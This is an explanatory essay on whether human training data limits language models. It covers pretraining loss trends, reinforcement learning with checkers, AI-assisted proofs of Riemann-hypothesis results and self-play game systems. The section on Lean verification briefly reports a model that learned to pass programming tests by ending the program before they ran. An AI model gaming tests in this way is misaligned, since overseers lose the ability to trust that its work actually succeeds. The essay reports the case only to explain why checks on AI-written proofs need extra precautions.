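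Checking a model's output before training on it adds information that the model did not have. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a set of problems are right, and an imperfect checker passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. About 93% of the solutions that pass are then right, and a model trained on them has better examples than its predecessor could reliably produce. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) showed that imperfect checkers can prevent collapse in this way. The remedy works best in mathematics and programming, where solutions are easy to check. For history or medicine, a developer has to rely on the judgement of another model or of people.

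### OpenAI's loss figures

For years, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining was still improving. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the log-perplexity of the company's base models on a fixed set of data kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The newest models score below 0.8, and one that scores about 0.76 has produced a series of new mathematical results.

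These differences are larger than they look because they compound with each token. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of $e^{-0.91}$, or about 40%, while 0.76 means about 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the newer model gives the actual text a probability about three million times as high as the older model does.

Two days later, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The estimate is rough because OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, few of them from after February 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026),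 a Chinese news report, gives METR's range for the speed-up as about four to ten times.

This appears to be strong evidence against the idea that pretraining has plateaued, and Raschka (2026) interprets it that way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. But the long plateau before 2026 also needs explaining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

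The models improved a great deal in that time. Replying to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He compared the losses with a capability index that combines many benchmarks. The table gives his figures for some of OpenAI's models, as reported by Faisal and 机器之心, with each loss converted into the typical probability of the correct token.

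| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Pachocki accepts that his measure misses advances outside pretraining. This makes it a poor way to judge whether overall progress in language models is slowing, though it is reasonable for pretraining alone.

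### How far the figures can be trusted

OpenAI's test data come from its own codebase, and code differs from most human writing. A developer could improve a model's score by raising the share of code in its training data, without making the model any better at predicting history or conversation. Raschka mentions the proportion of code as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. Pachocki says he chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most, and concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

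How a model divides text into tokens also affects the score. If a new tokenizer covers the same file with 10% fewer tokens, the average uncertainty per token rises, and a model that predicts the file as well as before goes from 0.91 to about 1.01. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. An uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress made before 2025, but it would not explain a drop that began almost two years later.

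The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, thinks this is possible but unlikely. He adds that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

Anthropic's curve makes it less likely that the bend in OpenAI's is an artefact. It starts at 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023, reaches 0.279 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and stays there until February 2025, according to 机器之心. It then drops to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year in the first two years and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026. That is a clear acceleration, but it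 is much milder than OpenAI's, so the choice of test data or OpenAI's own history may still have exaggerated the bend.

### Why the loss started falling faster

A falling loss alone does not show whether a developer found more human text, because larger networks, longer training, better methods and synthetic data can also lower it. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to AI systems doing some of the research.

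In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a plausible history in which OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply the computing power it had built up in the meantime. On this account, engineering trouble caused the flat stretch, and the steep drop is partly OpenAI catching up. gw offers this as the best explanation so far, not as established fact, and bases it on public remarks and guesses about which model is which.

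GPT-4.5 is some evidence that the supply of text was not yet the binding limit in early 2025. Mowshowitz attributes the model's lower loss to its size. If that is right, a bigger network could still lower the loss, and some of the flatness reflects OpenAI's decision to build its other models on smaller, cheaper networks.

Better methods have also contributed across the industry. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how quickly developers reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance, ranging from a halving every eight months to a fourfold reduction each year. These methods do not necessarily reduce the need for text to the same extent. For example, a method that trains a network twice as fast on the same text does not help a developer who has run out of text.

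Cotra and Denain ask for more data to interpret the acceleration, and Raschka would like the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. That plot would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. Testing the scarcity argument would also require figures that OpenAI has not published: how much human text each model was trained on, how often that text was repeated, and how much synthetic text was added.

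### What remains of the claim that progress is slowing

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress driven by supervised learning from human data alone was slowing. This was a fair description of OpenAI's base models at the time. Log-perplexity had fallen from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.902 for o3 in two years, although GPT-4.5 had done better. But the slowdown was not a sign that pretraining was nearing its limit, because within a year the loss was falling faster than at any time since GPT-3.5.

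They could reply that the newer models did not learn from human data alone. That is probably true, since rewritten and synthetic text are now common, but this reply would defend their claim as worded while weakening the conclusion they drew from it. If developers can keep improving base models by rewriting, generating and checking text, a shortage of human writing is a reason to change the training data, but not yet a reason to abandon the method.

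Their claim that the best sources are nearly used up may still be correct. No leading developer has published enough to confirm or refute it, and Epoch AI's estimated range for when the text runs out extends to 2032. Pachocki does expect the loss to improve more slowly eventually, as models approach the floor set by the unpredictability of the data, but he does not know where that floor is. He thinks small reductions in loss near the floor would bring larger gains in intelligence, but this is conjecture because nobody has trained a model that close to it.

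The years of flat loss also provide the best evidence for Silver and Sutton's positive proposal. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models improved sharply while their base models hardly changed, and the main addition was reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts.

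## Whether reinforcement learning takes a language model beyond its human data

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards probably accounts for much of the progress from GPT-4o to o3, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model things its human data never contained or only makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the base model still sets the limit, and a version of the claim that human data limits language models still holds.

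### One training step

Many developers use a method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. The model receives a problem and writes a group of $G$ separate attempts. A checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method then calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how it did compared with the rest of its group:

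$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success therefore scores $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Leaving out some refinements, the training step then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

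where $x$ is the problem and $y_i$ is an attempt. This makes the model more likely to write the tokens of the successful attempts and less likely to write those of the failed ones. The full method also limits how far one step can change the probabilities, and it usually penalises drift away from the starting model.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a successful attempt contains a mistake that the model later corrected, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. A checker that tests only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. Over many attempts this noise partly averages out, because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures.

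When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The table shows how often a group of eight includes both successes and failures, and how many attempts a model would need for a 50% chance of at least one success.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of eight with a mixed result | Attempts for an even chance of one success |
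|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | about 6,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 690 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 69 |
| 10% | 57% | 7 |
| 50% | 99% | 1 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the groups are wasted. An untrained network that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in $10^{500}$ chance of writing a particular solution of 100 tokens. A problem may have many correct solutions, but far too few to make success likely. Pretraining on human text raises the success rate enough for this kind of trial and error to start.

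### Training without worked solutions

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the clearest public test of how much reinforcement learning can do alone. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning, using problems whose answers a program could check. People supplied the problems and the correct answers but no worked solutions. Training rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.

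The model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it spent longer checking its work and trying other approaches.

Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as a case where self-generated data replaced expert data. This is accurate for the worked solutions, but the base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics. Zichen Liu and colleagues found in March 2025 that DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes produced text that questioned its own reasoning before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the pretraining text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's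 models, so R1-Zero's pretraining probably included some machine-written reasoning as well.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. Silver and Sutton expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language. Consistent with this, DeepSeek found that rewarding the model for keeping to one language lowered its scores, but only slightly. However, DeepSeek gave the model thousands of readable example solutions when it built the commercial version, R1.

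One experiment suggests that some of the gains from this kind of training have little to do with learning from the checker. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Since random rewards cannot teach mathematics, the researchers think the training made the model rely more on something it already did, which was writing computer code to work through problems. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so the result reflects Qwen more than the training method. Other researchers later found that Qwen had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining.

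### More ability or more reliability

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University put the question directly in April 2025. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

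The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. Averaged over problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, pass@k is closer to the share of problems a model can solve at all.

The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two problems.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
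|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Accuracy has tripled, but the model no longer solves problem B. This can happen because the same parameters handle both problems. About 94% of the groups on problem A contain a success, compared with 15% on problem B, so training strengthens whatever approach works on A. If B needs a different approach, the model gradually stops using it.

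Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the base models usually overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. In one comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved every problem the trained model did and four more. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing ability more reliable without adding to it. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did add new ability. This is awkward for critics of human data, because in these tests imitation widened the range of problems the model could solve more than its own experience did.

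The result has a weakness on AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base model's solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning behind most of the correct answers they examined. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess rarely passes the tests. Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in June 2025 with a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also right. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every $k$ on some mathematics tests. But another language model graded the reasoning, and it could have made mistakes.

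A second reply was that the training had been too short. In ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model nearly always solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it made. But pass@128 fell on some mathematics problems, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. That model had already learned to imitate R1's solutions, mainly in mathematics and code, so it had the most left to learn about the puzzles.

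Later experiments used artificial tasks so that researchers would know what a model had already seen. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two operations in a row. The model learned to combine them and could then handle longer chains than it had practised. Neither training on single operations nor supervised fine-tuning on the combined problems had this effect. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model, but not when they were too easy or far too hard. For an unfamiliar type of problem, reinforcement learning worked only if the pretraining data had included at least a few examples.

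Yiyou Sun and colleagues overcame the zero-reward problem on programming puzzles that their starting model never solved. Here too someone had to design partial credit, which the model first received for each test a program passed. Sun's team then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. After a long stretch with almost no progress, the model's success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

The experiments fit together reasonably well. Short training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more consistent and can narrow its range. Longer training on problems at the edge of the model's ability can produce skills that the base model did not show in any practical number of attempts. These new skills are usually combinations of old ones, so the base model still affects what further training can teach.

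Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI says that pretraining creates a model's capabilities, and that reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and prompting then elicit them. He says GPT-4 could already use step-by-step reasoning productively, and that this prompted OpenAI to develop reasoning models. But he also accepts that reasoning drastically increases what a model can do.

The distinction between ability and reliability matters less as tasks get longer. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 1 in $10^{50}$, too small for any feasible amount of sampling to produce the proof. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the chance of finishing is about 61%. Training can therefore let a model produce proofs that it could not produce in practice before, even if it learns no new kind of step.

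### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, learned partly from human data but mostly from its own proofs. It works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. According to its 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepMind first pretrained a network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on the roughly 100,000 human proofs that Silver and Sutton mention.

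AlphaProof needed many statements to practise on, so a language model translated about a million human-written problems into Lean, often in several versions, for a total of around 80 million statements. Some translations were wrong, but this did less harm than it might have, because AlphaProof could earn a reward by disproving a statement as well as by proving it. It searched for a proof, Lean checked the result, and training reinforced the steps that had worked. This loop produced the hundred million further proofs, a thousand for every human-written one.

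At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing DeepMind's score to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

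For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of the problem and trained on those first. Some were easier, so it could solve them and work up to the original, which is another way to avoid the zero-reward problem. Silver and Sutton also point out that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

AlphaProof needed the human proofs and problems for a good starting point. But they don't explain all of its skill, because a system that only imitated them could not have learned from the other hundred million examples. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence for combining human data with reinforcement learning, as Silver and Sutton recommend. It is weaker evidence that the share of human data can be small in general, because Lean can check large numbers of proofs automatically with little compute.

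### Tests with known answers

General-purpose language models have since overtaken specialised provers. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs in ordinary language and reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad.

Tier 4, the top tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems before the correction.

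A program marks the final answers, so the scores don't depend on a human grader's judgment. But mathematicians wrote the problems and already knew the answers. A perfect score would show that a model can match specialists across many fields, which no single mathematician can do, but not that it can find anything those specialists could not. Open problems are a better test of the claim that human data limits what models can do.

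### OpenAI's manuscripts and the zeros of the zeta function

Results on open problems began to come quickly in 2026. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, added ten more results, each solving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on one.

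On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model and sets out procedures for revising them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, drawn from roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed. Most came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

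Many of the proofs, but not all, have Lean versions, and OpenAI warns that some of the others could contain mistakes. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians who advised the company on the release have not endorsed the findings, and that OpenAI did not publish its prompts. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the advisers had asked companies to disclose this. People also chose the questions and decided which results to release.

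Specialists closely examined one of the results, which concerns the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros describe how the prime numbers are spread out. The 1859 Riemann hypothesis is that every zero apart from a well-understood set has a real part of exactly 1/2. Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and is called a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Someone at OpenAI edited the write-up to make it readable, and this was one of the results that did not follow the fixed procedure.

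Experts had worked through the AI's proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most of the consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one connected existing concepts in unexpected ways. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques it used.

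Human data therefore contained the ideas used in the proof, but not the proof itself, a possibility that Silver and Sutton's unqualified statement leaves out. The result therefore also looks less alien than the word "superhuman" suggests, and researchers who knew the field could follow the argument once they had it.

An earlier result from Anthropic also drew on decades of published research. The company asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude wrote a formal proof, two of Anthropic's mathematicians checked the paper, and the company thanked two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, for their help.

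### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, and he published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page statement instead of a paper. He said a written version would be unreadable because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Lean can confirm that an argument proves the theorem stated in a file, but people had to establish separately that this theorem was the Riemann Hypothesis. The next day, the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches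 it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the result.

The checks included more precautions than usual. They ran on a plain export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere. Two of the checkers have also been mathematically proved, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false argument. These precautions make sense when a model wrote the proof, because training against a checker rewards whatever the checker accepts. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a model that had learned during training to pass programming tests by ending the program before the tests could run.

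Andrew Sutherland at MIT published a record of the checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broadest conjectures of this kind. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

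Nobody seriously doubts that the proof is valid, but very few people understand it. Alpöge himself admits, in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean code to 76,000 lines, which may make the proof easier to understand.

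Alpöge still contributed considerably. According to Hindustan Times, he built on a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov settled a similar question in an easier setting. One of Stepanov's main tools comes from calculus and fails when applied to whole numbers. By Alpöge's account, he came up with a chain of transformations to use in its place, and Claude determined the length the chain needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced" him near the end. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in remarks to *The New York Times* quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Claude could also build on Mathlib, which hundreds of people had spent years developing.

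A human may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a proof on the same day, after almost 12 years of work without AI. Conrad considers it credible and free of major gaps, but he supervised Masullo's doctorate, and other mathematicians are still reading it. If the proof is correct, humans were able to prove the hypothesis without AI, although Masullo took far longer than Claude did.

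### Whether the ceiling claim survives

Models that began by predicting human text have now proved theorems that no person had proved, and defenders of language models count these results as a refutation of the ceiling claim. The results do refute the claim that a system built around human data cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. They are less decisive against the original ceiling claim, which was that such training can't take a system *far* beyond human ability. In the best-understood case, the proof combined known techniques in a way that specialists could soon follow. In the most famous case, a mathematician supplied the strategy. The models most clearly exceed people in speed and breadth, since no research group could settle hundreds of open problems across mathematics at an average of three hours each.

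Critics answer that these results came from reinforcement learning rather than human data. They argue that imitating people brings a model only to about their level, and that reinforcement learning took the models further where a reliable checker that was easy to run made it possible. Silver and Sutton had already claimed AlphaProof as an example of learning from experience, and could say the same of Claude's proof.

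Pachocki's evidence points partly the other way. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the major results began when it switched to a model with a much lower pretraining loss. A stronger base model may have made these results possible. But the new model may also have had better reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that separates the two. One useful experiment would be to give the base model the same open problems, a proof checker and an equal amount of computing power. If it eventually found many of the same proofs, reinforcement learning would mainly have made the search more efficient. If it found almost none, the critics' case would be much stronger.

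Even that result would not make human data unnecessary. GRPO needs successful attempts to learn from, and every system that has solved a major open problem this way started from a model trained on human text. So the ceiling applies to models that only imitate human data, with no outside check on their answers, and no leading developer still relies on imitation alone. The critics' remaining argument is about how much intellectual work can be checked.

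Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof does not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether skills carry over by training the same open model on mathematics in two ways. After supervised fine-tuning, it often got worse at unrelated tasks, but after reinforcement learning, it kept its other abilities and improved at some of them. They also examined more than 20 existing reasoning models, most of which had gained much less in other areas than in mathematics.

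When no program can check an answer, developers can have another language model grade it against a list of criteria. This extends reinforcement learning to essays, legal advice and medical questions. But the grader learned from human text and human ratings, so it may share the misconceptions and the bias toward flattery that critics worry about. Fiction is hard to grade because people disagree about its quality. In the same issue of thezvi, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how hard it is to get good prose from any current model, while the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks calls Google's Gemini Neon "great at writing".

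## Systems that learn without human examples

The models that proved new theorems in 2026 all learned from human text before they learned from a checker. Board games show what a system can do without first learning from human examples. DeepMind ran the cleanest comparison of the two approaches in 2017, on Go.

### AlphaGo Zero

The AlphaGo program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 first learned to imitate strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) introduced DeepMind's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Its neural network started with random parameters, so at first it played almost at random.

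Given a board position, the network produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a forecast $v$ of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps.

1. The program searches. From the current position it explores 1,600 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried. The share of the search that goes to each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi_a$. These are usually better than $p_a$, because looking ahead exposes some of the bad moves.
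2. The program plays. It picks a move according to $\pi_a$, then does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends.
3. The rules decide the winner. Each position gets a label $z$, which is 1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if not.
4. The network learns. Gradient descent changes the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

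The first term improves the forecast, the second moves the network's first guess towards the result of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network then makes the next search better. The second term has the same form as a language model's pretraining loss, but its target comes from the program's own search instead of a human writer.

To compare the two routes, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in expert games from an online Go server. This network played better at first, while AlphaGo Zero was still making near-random moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network was still better at predicting professionals' moves, getting about 54% right compared with 49% for AlphaGo Zero. Human beginners learn about ladders, long zigzag sequences that end in a capture, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero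 learned them only late in its training.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a bigger network for 40 days on 29 million games.

Self-play clearly beat imitation here. But the second network never practised after imitating humans, so the comparison does not show that starting from human data does lasting harm. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, make the stronger claim that removing human data raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. (On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven.) Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, a venture capital firm that has invested in Silver's company. Their two figures come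 from programs that also differed in network design, search method and training time. DeepMind's own ratings include a fairer comparison.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | None | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | None | 3,055 |

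AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some features that people had designed. It was rated 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee and 327 below AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero also beat it 89–11, but the designed features or the length of training could explain part of that advantage. AlphaGo Master had itself beaten top professionals in 60 online games without a loss. A Go program that started from human data could therefore still far exceed human level if it then trained through self-play.

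### What Go made easy

Go meets three conditions that few other problems meet. First, the program had the exact rules, so its search could work out the position after any move. DeepMind also built the rules into AlphaZero, a later version that also mastered chess, although Harris (2025) writes in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* that AlphaZero never learned them from anyone. MuZero, a successor from 2019, learned to plan without being given the rules, but the game software still rejected illegal moves on the real board and reported the winner.

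Games are also easy for a program to produce in large numbers. A person who finished one game an hour, around the clock, would need about 560 years to play 4.9 million. Every game has a winner, even when neither player knows how to play well, so a program playing a copy of itself always has both a win and a loss to learn from. By contrast, a language model that attempts a proof eight times and fails each time learns nothing from those attempts.

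Programs that learn without human examples still make mistakes. KataGo, a free Go program that also learned by self-play, plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. It eventually won more than 97% of their games, although amateurs could easily beat this opponent. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This worked because KataGo fails to detect when such a group is in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this method and beat a similar program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

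In self-play, both sides share a blind spot, so neither exploits it and training never corrects it. For much the same reason, a language model learns the misconceptions that human writers share. KataGo learned nothing from people, but an outsider still had to find its mistake.

### StarCraft, Dota 2 and Minecraft

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players cannot see most of what their opponents are doing, and they choose among roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. Strategies also beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that plays only its latest version can keep switching strategies without improving overall. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues went back to human data for AlphaStar, which DeepMind published in 2019. They trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and this alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players.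 They then had it play for 44 days in a league of opponents, some of which trained only to find its weaknesses. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

Human data still mattered during the league. The training penalised AlphaStar for drifting too far from human play and rewarded it for following openings that people had used. When the researchers removed all of this, the program became much weaker.

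OpenAI Five is the best counterexample. It beat the world champions at Dota 2, another complex team game, in April 2019 without learning from any human games. But it needed about 45,000 years of simulated play, and OpenAI restricted the game to 17 of its more than 100 characters. OpenAI also gave it a good deal of human guidance by scripting some minor decisions and rewarding things that experienced players know tend to lead to a win, such as collecting gold.

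Minecraft has no opponent and no clear winner. Players explore a randomly generated world and gather materials, and finding a diamond takes thousands of actions in roughly the right order. DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, was the first system to learn to find diamonds from scratch, without recordings of human play. It needed up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play, and found a diamond in only a small fraction of its games.

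The researchers helped here too. In each game, DreamerV3 earned a reward the first time it reached each of 12 milestones, which included obtaining a log, a wooden pickaxe, an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. The researchers also made blocks easier to break, because a player who acts randomly rarely keeps hitting the same block for long enough.

The list of milestones makes the search much shorter. Suppose success takes $n$ correct choices in a row, with $b$ options each time. If the only reward comes at the end, a learner that guesses needs about $b^n$ attempts. If a reward follows each correct choice, and the learner remembers that choice, about $nb$ guesses are enough. With 12 choices and 10 options each, that is a trillion attempts compared with 120 guesses. Whoever wrote the list already knew how to get a diamond, but nobody can write the full list in advance for an unsolved scientific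 problem.

### Language models that set their own exercises

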